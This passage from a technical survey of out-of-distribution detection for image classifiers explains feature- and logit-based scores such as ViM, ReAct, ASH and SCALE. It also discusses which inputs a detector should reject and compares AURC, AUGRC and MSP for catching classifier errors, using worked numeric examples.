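In 2019 tests on 24 combinations of network, training set and OOD set, GRAM was the best detector in 15 and matched the best in six, although ODIN and Mahalanobis had been tuned on OOD images. The networks were ResNets and DenseNets trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. For those trained on CIFAR-100, GRAM's average FPR95 was 6.6%, compared with 80.9% for MSP.

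However, GRAM did poorly when CIFAR-100 images were the OOD data for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Gram matrices commonly describe texture and style. Sastry and Oore found that the early layers, which respond to simple visual patterns, contributed most to detection. GRAM therefore seems to react mostly to style, so it could reject a sketch of a zebra that the classifier labels correctly.

### ViM step by step

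A score based only on features may ignore how well the image fits any particular class, which is the opposite of the weakness in logit-based scores. ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines features and logits by adding an imaginary "none of these" class to the classifier.

1. ViM first shifts the feature space to a new origin, *o* = −*W*⁺*b*, where *W*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the weight matrix. This choice absorbs the constants *b* of the last layer, so that each logit depends only on the shifted features and the weights.
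2. It then finds the *D* directions in which the shifted training features are largest on average, using the eigenvectors of *X*ᵀ*X*, where each row of *X* holds the features of one training image. These directions span the principal subspace. Wang and colleagues used 200,000 training images and set *D* to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and to 512 for the others.
3. For a new image, ViM removes the part of the shifted features that lies in the principal subspace. The length of what remains is the residual, *R*(*x*).
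4. Residuals and logits have different scales, so ViM multiplies the residual by a constant α, equal to the average top logit of the training images divided by their average residual. The product α*R*(*x*) is the virtual logit.
5. Finally, ViM adds the virtual logit to the real ones and applies softmax. The probability of the imaginary class is high for images that look out-of-distribution.

Ranking images by this probability is the same as ranking them by a simple difference. With the sign set so that higher means more in-distribution, the score is

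S(x) = energy − α R(x)

Suppose the training images have an average top logit of 10 and an average residual of 4, so α is 2.5. A zebra photograph with an energy score of 10 and a residual of 4 has a ViM score of 10 − 2.5 × 4 = 0. An okapi photograph with an energy score of 11 and a residual of 6 has a ViM score of 11 − 2.5 × 6 = −4. The okapi has the higher energy score but the lower ViM score, and ViM gives the imaginary class a probability of 0.98 for the okapi and 0.5 for the zebra.

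ViM's main assumption is that training features lie close to a flat subspace and that OOD features lie farther from it. The method needs training images and a value for *D*, although Wang and colleagues found that a wide range of values worked about equally well. The predicted label can still come from the real logits, so classification accuracy stays the same.

In the original 2022 tests on BiT, ViM had an average AUROC of 90.9% over OpenImage-O, textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-O. Energy averaged 78.5%, the residual alone 84.1% and Mahalanobis 86.6%. ImageNet-O, whose images were selected because they fool detectors, increased the lead of the feature-based scores, since MSP scored only 57.1% on it. Without that dataset, ViM averaged 93.3% and the next best method, ReAct, 90.3%.

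ViM came only third on iNaturalist, with 89.3%, behind KL matching (93.0%) and ReAct (91.5%). The iNaturalist images had the smallest average residual of the four datasets, 4.65, compared with 8.16 for textures. Plants and animals evidently produce features much like those of the training images, so the residual adds little to energy.

### ReAct, ASH and SCALE

Another group of methods changes the penultimate features, recomputes the logits and then applies an ordinary score, usually energy. ReAct does this by clipping large activations:

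h′ᵢ = min(hᵢ, c)

Sun, Guo and Li noticed that OOD images tended to produce very high activations in a few units of a ResNet-50, whereas ID activations were more even. These high activations can raise the logits enough to make an OOD image look ID. Clipping limits this effect and leaves most ID activations unchanged.

Suppose the zebra logit is the sum of six activations and the other logits are low enough to ignore. A zebra photograph has the activations (0.9, 0.8, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6), which add up to 5.0. An okapi photograph has (0.2, 4.6, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2), which add up to 5.8, so the okapi scores higher. Clipping the activations at *c* = 1 leaves the zebra's unchanged but reduces the okapi's 4.6 to 1. The okapi's total falls to 2.2, and the zebra now scores higher.

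ReAct needs ID images to set *c*, normally as a percentile of their activations. Sun, Guo and Li used the 90th percentile, which was 1.00 for their ResNet-50. On ImageNet-1K, with iNaturalist, two scene collections and a texture collection as OOD data, clipping at this value reduced the energy score's average FPR95 from 58.4% to 31.4%. At the 65th percentile, the FPR95 was 74.6%, worse than without clipping. The assumption about extreme activations fails on some networks. When Wang and colleagues applied ReAct to RepVGG, another convolutional network, its average AUROC was 49.1%, no better than chance.

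Clipping can change the predicted class. If the zebra logit depends on a single stripe detector with an activation of 3, and the horse logit is the sum of two activations of 0.9, the classifier predicts "zebra" by 3 to 1.8. After clipping at 1, it predicts "horse" by 1.8 to 1. In the ImageNet test, accuracy fell from 75.1% to 73.8% when the label came from the clipped features.

ASH seems to do the reverse of ReAct, since it keeps the largest activations and removes the rest. Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022), in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set every activation below the image's own *p*-th percentile to zero. They tested three ways of treating the others. ASH-P leaves them alone, ASH-B replaces them all with one constant, and ASH-S multiplies them by exp(*r*), where

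r = (sum of all activations) / (sum of the activations kept)

Because the percentile comes from the image itself, ASH needs no training data, only a value for *p*. Djurisic and colleagues assumed that a network's features contain far more than the classifier needs, so simplifying them heavily would do little harm. This assumption does not explain why simplification improves detection, and they asked other researchers for an explanation. Even setting the remaining activations to random numbers between 0 and 10 gave a lower FPR95 than plain energy.

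On the ResNet-50 and the four OOD datasets from the ReAct experiment, ASH-S had an FPR95 of 22.8% and an AUROC of 95.1%, compared with 31.4% and 93.0% for ReAct. ASH-S removed 90% of the activations. If the classifier also used the altered features to predict the label, its accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.0%.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, argued that the multiplication is what improves detection. Their method, SCALE, computes the same *r* as ASH-S but multiplies every activation by exp(*r*) and removes none. When a few units account for most of the total activation, as in the okapi example, the activations ASH-S would keep add up to nearly the full sum, so *r* is close to 1. A more even pattern gives a larger *r* and therefore a larger boost.

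The same two images show the effect of each step if ASH and SCALE use the three largest of the six activations to calculate *r*:

| Treatment | Zebra logit | Okapi logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| ReAct, clipping at 1 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| ASH-P, pruning only | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| ASH-S, pruning and scaling | 16.7 | 15.8 |
| SCALE, scaling only | 29.8 | 17.3 |

Although their formulas differ, ReAct and SCALE both lower an image's relative score when its activation is concentrated in a few units. Pruning alone makes the ranking worse in this example because it removes more activation from the zebra's even pattern than from a concentrated one.

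Xu and colleagues derived the same result for activations that follow a Gaussian distribution with negative values set to zero, if ID images have a higher mean relative to the spread. AUROC also fell steadily in their experiments as they pruned more. Djurisic and colleagues, however, found that pruning 60% of the activations improved the energy score's average AUROC from 86.2% to 89.0%. The effect of pruning may depend on the test data, but both groups found that adding the scaling step to pruning helped.

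In the 2023 OpenOOD tests for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K, SCALE had an AUROC of 81.4% on near-OOD data and 96.5% on far-OOD data. ASH-S had 79.6% and 96.5%, and energy had 75.9% and 89.5%. SCALE improved on ASH almost entirely on near-OOD images. Like ASH, SCALE requires the user to choose a percentile but needs no training data. Xu and colleagues used the 85th percentile, and detection got worse at higher values.

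They also claim that SCALE cannot change the predicted class, which is true only if the last layer has no bias term *b*. Their formula scales *Wh* but not *b*. If *Wh* is (2, 1) and *b* is (0, 1.5), the logits are (2, 2.5) and the second class wins. Multiplying the features by 3 changes the logits to (6, 4.5), and the first class wins. Accuracy in their ImageNet test stayed at 76.18%, so such changes must have been rare or cancelled out.

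### NNGuide and fDBD

Two other hybrids use distances to adjust a score based on the logits. NNGuide, from *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), multiplies a base score such as energy by the image's average similarity to its *k* nearest training images, giving more weight to training images with a high base score. An image with an energy score of 12 and a similarity of 0.5 gets 6, while one with an energy score of 9 and a similarity of 0.9 gets 8.1, so a confident prediction counts for less when the features are unfamiliar. In the original tests on a ResNet-50, NNGuide combined with ReAct had an FPR95 of 19.7% and an AUROC of 95.5%. It needs stored training features, a value for *k* and a non-negative base score. The predicted class stays the same unless the base score comes from altered features.

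fDBD starts from how far the features would have to move for the classifier to choose another class. If *m* is the predicted class and w_k is the row of *W* for class *k*, the distance to the boundary between *m* and *k* is

D_k = (z_m − z_k) / ‖w_m − w_k‖

*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (fDBD, 2023) averages this distance over all the other classes and divides by the distance between *h* and the mean of the training features. The division corrects for the tendency of features far from the mean to be far from the boundaries too, whether the image is ID or OOD. fDBD relies on the assumption that ID features lie further from the boundaries than OOD features at the same distance from the mean. It needs only the training mean, has no setting to tune and doesn't change the predicted label. With 1,000 classes, one similar class barely lowers the average, so fDBD, like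 GradNorm, hardly penalises an image for resembling two known classes.

Researchers have continued to combine these approaches. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) joins an activation-shaping score to a distance score and reports an FPR95 4.91 points lower than SCALE's and an AUROC about one point higher. The shaping score was weak on textures, and the distance score compensated for it, much as the residual compensates for the energy score in ViM.

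### Inputs, requirements and assumptions

Of these scores, only ReAct, ASH and SCALE, and scores built on them, can change the predicted class. The scores otherwise differ in what the user must supply and what properties the network must have.

| Score | Computed from | ID images needed beforehand | Settings | Assumption about ID images, compared with OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Probabilities | None | None | One class is clearly ahead |
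| KL matching | Probabilities | Held-out images | None | Probabilities follow a pattern typical of a class |
| MLS | Logits | None | None | The top logit is higher |
| Energy | Logits | None | None at *T* = 1 | The logits are higher overall |
| ODIN | Probabilities and image gradient | None | *T*, ε | A small change to the image raises the score more |
| GradNorm | Features and probabilities | None | None | Features are larger and probabilities less even |
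| Mahalanobis | Features | Labelled training images | None for the plain version; ε and layer weights for the full one | Features lie near the centre of a Gaussian class cluster |
| KNN | Direction of features | Training images | *k* | Training images point in nearly the same direction |
| GRAM | Many layers and predicted class | Training and held-out images | Powers, fixed at 1 to 10 | Channel correlations stay within the class's range |
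| ViM | Features and logits | Training images | *D* | Features lie closer to the principal subspace |
| ReAct | Clipped features, then usually energy | Sample for the percentile | Percentile | Fewer extreme activations |
| ASH | Pruned features, then usually energy | None | Percentile, variant | The largest activations carry enough information |
| SCALE | Scaled features, then energy | None | Percentile | Activation is spread more evenly |
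| NNGuide | Base score and features | Training images | *k*, base score | Confident training images lie nearby |
| fDBD | Logits, features and weights | Training mean | None | Features lie further from class boundaries at the same distance from the mean |

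## Deciding which inputs the detector should reject

A score only ranks images. To evaluate that ranking, researchers have to label every test image "accept" or "reject", and they do this in at least five ways. They disagree about ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong and about images with covariate shift.

### Five targets

In the table, "shifted" means an image of a known class with covariate shift, such as the sketch of a zebra.

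| Target | ID, correct label | ID, wrong label | Shifted, correct label | Shifted, wrong label | New class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes only | Accept | Accept | Left out | Left out | Reject |
| New classes and all covariate shift | Accept | Accept | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Full-spectrum detection | Accept | Accept | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| SCOD | Accept | Reject | Left out | Left out | Reject |
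| Model-specific detection | Accept | Reject | Accept | Reject | Reject |

Most comparisons use new classes only. The marks then come from the datasets alone, so one set of marks serves every classifier.

A detector could also be asked to reject all covariate shift, a target that Averly and Chao trace to *Generalized ODIN*. This fits the literal meaning of "out-of-distribution", but it is hard to decide where a distribution ends. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images step by step, and a ResNet-34's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. After the first step, the classifier was still right on about four in five images, and nothing in the images shows whether they had already become OOD.

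*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) takes the opposite position. A good model should generalise beyond its training images, and rewarding a detector for rejecting restyled images of known classes works against that goal. Full-spectrum detection therefore accepts all such images, including those the classifier gets wrong.

SCOD stands for selective classification in the presence of out-of-distribution (OOD) data. In selective classification, a classifier may decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, chose this name to stress that classification is the real goal. On this view, an OOD image matters because acting on the label the classifier gives it is harmful, as is acting on a wrong label for an ordinary image.

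Averly and Chao propose model-specific detection, which rejects every image the classifier gets wrong, whatever the cause, and accepts the rest. Guérin and colleagues had already argued for the same goal under the name out-of-model-scope detection, where a model's scope is the set of inputs it labels correctly.

### Six images and two winners

Six invented images are enough to show how much depends on this choice:

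| Image | MSP | MLS |
|---|---|---|
| ID, correct label | 0.99 | 12 |
| ID, correct label | 0.95 | 10 |
| ID, wrong label | 0.45 | 11 |
| Shifted, correct label | 0.90 | 7 |
| Shifted, wrong label | 0.40 | 6.5 |
| New class | 0.70 | 5 |

Suppose first that the detector should reject only new classes and that the test leaves out the shifted images. There are three images to accept and one to reject, which makes three pairs. MSP ranks two pairs correctly but scores the wrongly labelled ID image (0.45) below the new-class image (0.70), so its AUROC is 2/3, or 0.67. MLS gives all three ID images at least 10 and the new-class image 5, so its AUROC is 1.00.

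Now suppose the detector should reject every error. Three images have correct labels and three do not, which makes nine pairs. Every correctly labelled image has an MSP of at least 0.90 and no other image exceeds 0.70, so MSP has an AUROC of 1.00. MLS gives the wrongly labelled ID image a score of 11, higher than two of the correctly labelled images, so it ranks seven of the nine pairs correctly and has an AUROC of 0.78.

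The same counting gives the AUROC for all five targets:

| Target | MSP | MLS |
|---|---|---|
| New classes only | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| New classes and all covariate shift | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Full-spectrum detection | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| SCOD | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Model-specific detection | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Each method's scores are the same in every row, but MLS performs best whenever the detector should accept the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images, and MSP performs best whenever it should reject them.

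The pattern is similar with real photographs. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) compared how MSP and MLS rank ImageNet-1K images and a hand-checked set of images from new classes. The two scores ranked the new-class images almost identically. The main difference was that MLS ranked misclassified ImageNet-1K images higher, which helps it when the detector should reject only new classes and hurts it when the detector should reject all errors. In the invented example, MLS is also better at ranking the new class at the bottom, but it did not have this advantage on the real images.

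The target can also change the threshold. To accept all three ID images, MSP needs a threshold of 0.45, which also accepts the new-class image. If it only has to accept the two correctly labelled ID images, the threshold can rise to 0.95, which rejects the new-class image but also the correctly labelled shifted image at 0.90. For MLS the threshold is 10 in both cases. When Averly and Chao set the threshold on correctly labelled ID images instead of all ID images, all five detectors they tried on a ResNet-50 accepted fewer new-class images, and MSP improved the most.

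### Letting the classifier's answers decide

Under Averly and Chao's rule, a detector should reject the inputs its classifier gets wrong, so it may need to accept a sketch for one network and reject the same sketch for another. Four other targets are special cases of this rule. If the classifier labels every ID image correctly and every shifted image wrongly, the detector should reject new classes and all covariate shift. If the classifier labels every ID image and every shifted image correctly, its only errors are on new classes, and the rule becomes full-spectrum detection. The rule becomes SCOD when the test set has no covariate shift, whatever the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier also labels every ID image in that test set correctly, the rule becomes the new-classes-only target.

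The dispute over the sketch therefore becomes a question that an experiment can answer, namely how often the classifier labels such images correctly. Averly and Chao checked two classifiers on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. One was an ordinary ResNet-50. The other was CLIP-ResNet-50, a network that learned from images paired with text and classifies by comparing an image with the class names. They also set an MSP threshold that accepted 95% of ID images and counted how many renditions passed:

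| Classifier | Renditions labelled correctly | Renditions accepted by MSP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.2% | 71.6% |
| CLIP-ResNet-50 | 60.6% | 92.3% |

Neither accepting nor rejecting every rendition suits these classifiers. Accepting them all would pass on wrong labels for 63.8% of renditions with ResNet-50 and 39.4% with CLIP. Rejecting them all would discard correct labels for 36.2% with ResNet-50 and 60.6% with CLIP. Scoring detectors by that second rule would also make CLIP, the better classifier, look worse, because every accepted rendition counts against the detector and the detector accepts more renditions with CLIP.

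Lower accuracy on ordinary photographs could explain part of CLIP's higher acceptance rate, but not all of it. CLIP-ResNet-50 is less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNetV2, a newer collection of ordinary photographs (59.5% against 72.4%). If it is also unsure about many ID images, the threshold has to be low to accept 95% of them, so more renditions will pass too. But a larger CLIP model scored 75.8% on ImageNetV2, better than ResNet-50, and labelled 87.7% of the renditions correctly, and MSP still accepted 96.1% of them.

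MSP is not a good detector here either. With ResNet-50, it accepted 71.6% of the renditions, but the classifier labeled only 36.2% correctly, so at least 35.4% of all the renditions were accepted with a wrong label. For CLIP-ResNet-50, it was at least 31.7%. These figures show that rejecting every rendition is the wrong target for these classifiers, but a better detector could still catch many of the errors that MSP accepts.

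The assumption behind rejecting all covariate shift held on one dataset, ImageNet-A, where ResNet-50 labelled none of the images correctly. ImageNet-A consists of photographs chosen because a classifier had mislabelled them, but CLIP-ResNet-50 still labelled 22.8% of them correctly.

### Jaeger and colleagues' three pitfalls

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) examined how researchers test their methods and came to a similar conclusion. They describe three pitfalls.

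**Separate fields with incompatible tests.** Four groups of researchers study how to catch a classifier's failures, under the names misclassification detection, OOD detection, selective classification and uncertainty quantification. Each group has its own metrics and baselines, and methods from different groups are seldom compared. Some metrics require probabilities, so they can't evaluate scores such as distances. AUROC accepts any score but takes the classifier's mistakes as given. A method that retrains the classifier changes those mistakes, so it is tested on a different set of mistakes from other methods. If retraining adds many errors that are easy to detect, AUROC rises even though the system gets worse.

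Jaeger and colleagues recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) instead. AURC is the share of wrong labels among the accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, so lower is better. Accepting the six invented images one at a time from the highest MSP down gives error shares of 0, 0, 0, 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6, which average 0.19. Ranking them by MLS gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, 2/5 and 3/6, which average 0.33. Extra mistakes raise AURC even when the detector ranks them all at the bottom, so a method cannot improve its score by damaging the classifier.

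One of their comparisons is between ConfidNet, which trains an additional network to estimate confidence, and Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many predictions made with random units switched off. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had the better AUROC for separating mistakes from correct labels. But averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and the softmax score from Monte Carlo dropout had the better AURC (0.067 against 0.073, where lower is better). Differences in classifier accuracy mostly don't affect comparisons of post-hoc detectors, because the detectors share one frozen classifier. ReAct can change the predicted labels, though, which is partly why Averly and Chao left it out of their study.

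Benchmarks cover too few causes of failure. OOD papers test almost exclusively on new classes, and the other three fields test mostly on ordinary ID images. A deployed classifier also receives images of known classes that differ from its training data, such as medical scans from another hospital's machine, satellite images from another season or photos of an animal breed missing from the training set. Jaeger and colleagues consider the term "near-OOD" misleading because these images are nearer to the training data than any new class is.

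Many OOD papers say that classifiers fail silently and that a detector should catch the failures, but then test whether the detector can recognise images from another dataset. This test does not match the stated purpose, because it rewards a detector for accepting an ID image that the classifier has misclassified. Jaeger and colleagues exempt anomaly detection from this criticism, where there may be no classifier whose mistakes can be counted.

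Guérin and colleagues measured the gap between the two tasks by simulating a perfect OOD detector, which accepts every ID image and rejects every OOD image. They paired each of two networks with nine new-class test sets. In most of these 18 cases, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors, and all the missed errors were on ID images.

That percentage depends heavily on the mix of images, and when new classes are rare, even a perfect OOD detector can miss most errors. A classifier with 93.7% accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 ID images. If the test adds 10,000 new-class images, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If it adds only 100, the same detector catches 100 of 730, or 14%.

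Jaeger and colleagues also suggest a compromise for researchers who specifically want to study new classes, which is to leave out the ID images that the classifier gets wrong. Counting these images as "accept" rewards the wrong behaviour, but counting them as "reject" mixes a second task into the result. In the six-image example, leaving them out keeps two correctly labelled ID images and one new-class image, and MSP and MLS both score 1.00. MLS's entire lead on new classes came from one misclassified ID image.

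### Uncertain, unusual and new

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that no choice of score or test set can fully repair detectors built on an ordinary classifier. Logit-based scores measure whether the classifier is unsure which known class to choose, while feature-based scores measure whether an image's features lie far from those of the training images. Neither property is the same as coming from a different distribution.

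A classifier trained only on cats and dogs learns whatever features distinguish cats from dogs. Training doesn't require it to learn what sets aeroplanes apart from both, so an aeroplane that happens to have some of those features may receive a confident label, although it looks nothing like either animal.

Li and colleagues produced such a case by training a ResNet-18 on the aeroplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, which it classified with 95% accuracy. The features of dogs, a class left out of training, overlapped almost completely with those of cats, and the Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, barely better than chance. The opposite error occurs with ordinary photographs that contain several objects. These are ID, but the classifier's choice among the objects is uncertain, and logit-based scores separated them from new-class images with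 an AUROC of only about 0.6.

Li and colleagues estimated how much any feature-based detector could achieve by training a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features, which a real detector never has together. Even with features from a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on difficult new classes. The result shows that a larger network had not removed the overlap between ID and OOD features. Li and colleagues call the shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate some of the remaining images.

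They also tested popular remedies:

- Hybrid scores such as ViM did not consistently beat MSP or Mahalanobis.
- Training the network to be uncertain on a collection of outliers improved detection on most new-class sets, but it cut accuracy on images with covariate shift by more than 10%.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked only for new classes similar to its training examples. A classifier of keyboards and porcupines that had seen cups and skyscrapers as "anything else" could recognise bottles and cans as new, but not hamsters and mice.

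Modelling the training distribution directly does not solve the problem either, because an image that is fairly common under that distribution can be far more common under another. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ID values from a normal distribution centred on 0 and OOD values from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Using the true ID density as the score gives −2 and 2 the same score, although 2 is much more likely to be OOD, and the AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model centred far to the left ranks smaller values as more in-distribution and reaches about 0.92.

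What a detector needs is a comparison of the two densities. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, show this formally for the SCOD target. The best rule combines two quantities, the risk *r*(*x*) that the label is wrong if the image is ID, and the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density. Apart from ties, it rejects an image when

r(x) + λ · p_out(x) / p_in(x) > t

where *t* is the threshold and λ sets how much the second quantity counts. Suppose λ is 0.05. An image with a risk of 0.01 and a density ratio of 20 gets 0.01 + 1 = 1.01, while one with a risk of 0.30 and a ratio of 0.1 gets 0.305. The rule rejects the first image before the second. MSP, which at best estimates 1 − *r*(*x*), does the reverse. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) makes the same point about the largest logit, which also contains no information about the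 OOD density.

The weight λ should rise with the share of OOD images and with the cost of accepting one. This fits Xia and Bouganis's observation that the relative performance of SCOD methods changes with both. Franc and colleagues also prove that no method can reliably learn the best rule from ID images alone unless it makes assumptions about the distributions. They propose learning it from ID images plus an unlabelled mixture of ID and OOD images. A deployed system might be able to supply the mixture.

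These results rule out a guarantee, but a score can be useful without one. MSP's AUROC of 76% on OpenOOD's near-OOD images is well above the 50% expected by chance, though far from perfect. How much the criticism matters also depends on the target. Low confidence on a photograph of several objects is a false alarm if the detector is meant to find new classes, but it may be justified if the aim is to catch wrong labels. A confident label on a new class is a failure under all five targets.

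### When a correct label is not enough

The case for rejecting errors depends on someone wanting to use the labels. A biologist searching camera-trap photographs for an unrecorded species wants to find the new class, and misclassified known animals are a distraction. If the biologist inspects the six invented images from the lowest score up, the new class comes first under MLS and third under MSP, after two misclassified images of known classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky give data collection and continual learning, in which a system keeps adding classes, as practical uses of new-class detection.

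Field photographs also vary with weather, light and camera, so full-spectrum detection is probably the best target for such a search. A detector that rejects photographs because of fog would fill the biologist's queue with familiar animals.

In other settings the labels do matter, but a classifier can get one right by luck. Suppose a camera fails and sends black frames to a classifier with two equally common classes. About half of its labels will be right. An engineer would want to reject every frame, but model-specific detection marks the correctly labeled ones "accept" and the rest "reject", although the images are identical and no score could tell them apart.

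Work on landing aircraft by camera includes both views. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) follows Guérin and colleagues in treating OOD detection as at best a rough proxy for a model's errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the system's internal representation of the situation. It proposes discarding a prediction if the network's internal features lack the content its predictions normally rely on, even when the image looks normal and the output is confident. It also calls such inputs "out-of-model-scope", which is confusing because its test checks the basis for a prediction and can reject one that is correct.

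## Where maximum softmax probability leads: detecting the classifier's own mistakes

Maximum softmax probability (MSP), the oldest and simplest score, is hard to beat at catching a classifier's mistakes. Four studies from 2022 to 2026 compared it with other scores at this task on ordinary in-distribution (ID) images, and none found a score that was consistently better. Whether MSP is also the best detector overall depends on which other scores the studies included and on how many of the inputs to be rejected are misclassified ID images rather than images from new classes.

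### AURC and AUGRC

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which Jaeger and colleagues recommend, averages the risk, or share of wrong labels among the accepted images, over all thresholds. To write it as a formula, sort *N* images from the highest score to the lowest, and let *E*(*k*) be the number of wrong labels among the top *k*. Then

AURC = (1/N) Σₖ E(k)/k

The area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC) divides by the number of all images instead of the number accepted:

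AUGRC = (1/N) Σₖ E(k)/N

Each term in this sum is the share of all images that are both wrong and accepted. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a classifier labels four images and gets one wrong. One score ranks the error third and another ranks it last:

| | 1 accepted | 2 accepted | 3 accepted | 4 accepted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC, error third | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0.146 |
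| AURC, error last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.0625 |
| AUGRC, error third | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.125 |
| AUGRC, error last | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.0625 |

The best a score can do is rank the error last. Even then, neither measure reaches zero, because accepting all four images always includes the error. Software that interpolates between the four points gives slightly different values.

Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC in 2024. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) reports their objection that AURC relies on the risk at fixed thresholds and therefore does not reflect the performance of the whole system. The formulas also show that the few most confident predictions dominate AURC. With four images ranked by confidence and one error, moving the error from first place to second lowers AURC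 by 0.25, while moving it from third to last lowers AURC by only 0.083. AUGRC falls by 0.0625 at every step.

AURC and AUGRC can rank the same two confidence scores in opposite orders. Suppose a classifier makes five predictions and two are wrong. If score A ranks the errors first and last, from most to least confident, its AURC is 0.497 and its AUGRC is 0.24. If score B ranks them second and third, its AURC is 0.413 and its AUGRC is 0.28. Lower values are better, so B is better by AURC and A is better by AUGRC.

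AUGRC is also closely related to AUROC. It equals (*M* + *E*(*E* + 1)/2)/*N*², where *M* is the number of pairs in which a wrong label scores higher than a correct one and *E* is the total number of errors. Post-hoc scores that don't change the classifier's labels all have the same *E*, so AUGRC ranks them in exactly the same order as the AUROC for separating correct labels from wrong ones. In the example, A misorders three of the six pairs and B misorders four, so A is better on both metrics. The choice between AUGRC and AUROC matters only when a method also changes the classifier's labels.

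### Why MSP tracks error

A classifier mislabels an ID image when it scores another known class above the right one. MSP helps detect these mistakes because it depends only on how far the top class scores above the others. If the probabilities are accurate, rejecting the images with the lowest MSP first removes the most likely errors first. Training encourages accurate probabilities, because the usual loss is lowest when the classifier gives each class its true probability.

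MLS, energy and KNN depend more on how familiar an image looks. A husky that resembles a wolf can have a high top logit and lie close to many training photographs of both animals, but neither fact helps decide whether "husky" is the right label.

Neural networks are often overconfident, but MSP can still detect their mistakes, as Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022) show with a simulation in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*. They compared two imaginary models that predict the same labels. The first reports its true chance *p* of being right, and the second reports 0.9 + 0.1*p*, which is never below 90%. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first model and 0.45 for the second. Both had an AUROC of 0.82 for separating correct labels from wrong ones, because compressing the confidences into a narrower range does not change their order.

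Bernhardt and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling cannot affect failure detection either. This is true for two classes, where MSP always rises with the gap between the logits. With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change how images rank by MSP, as it did with the logits (10, 9, 0) and (5, 0, 0) earlier.

### Averly and Chao's ImageNet experiment

Averly and Chao compared MSP, MLS, energy, GradNorm and ViM on ImageNet-1K classifiers, including ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, a ResNet-50 trained with a newer recipe, CLIP-ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They tested covariate shift on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and a collection of sketches. The eight new-class sets were house numbers, textures, two scene collections, iNaturalist, ImageNet-O, and an easy and a hard selection of other ImageNet categories.

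They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of the ID images that the classifier labelled correctly. They then measured the share of misclassified ID images and the share of images from new classes that each detector wrongly accepted. MSP accepted the smallest share of misclassified ID images with every classifier.

The F1 score measured performance under covariate shift. It combines precision, the share of accepted images that the classifier labelled correctly, and recall, the share of correctly labelled images that the detector accepted. MSP generally had the highest F1. The hard part was accepting a correctly labelled painting or sketch while rejecting a mislabelled ordinary photograph. On ImageNet-R, MSP separated these two groups much better than energy did.

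Averly and Chao also found that F1 was higher for classifiers that were more robust to covariate shift, and concluded that these classifiers' errors are easier to detect. Part of that trend comes from how F1 is calculated. A detector that accepts every image catches no errors, but it has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the classifier's accuracy. On ImageNet-R, its F1 would be 0.53 with ResNet-50, which labels 36.2% of the images correctly, and 0.75 with CLIP-ResNet-50, which labels 60.6% correctly. MSP's lead is unaffected because it comes from comparing detectors on the same classifier.

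No score was best overall on new classes. Averaged over the eight datasets, MSP tended to do worse than other scores on the most accurate classifiers, but with CLIP-ResNet-50 it wrongly accepted the fewest images. GradNorm got worse as the classifiers became more accurate, both on new classes and on ID mistakes.

Better classifiers generally make detection easier, but the ResNet-50 with the newer recipe was an exception. It was more accurate than many of the other networks, but its mistakes were harder to catch. The recipe includes longer training, heavier data augmentation and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct class. Averly and Chao suspect that some of these techniques make overconfidence worse. The simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues shows that overconfidence alone would not make mistakes harder to catch, so the recipe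 must also have changed the order in which the network ranks its predictions. MSP was still the best of the five scores on this network.

### FD-Shifts

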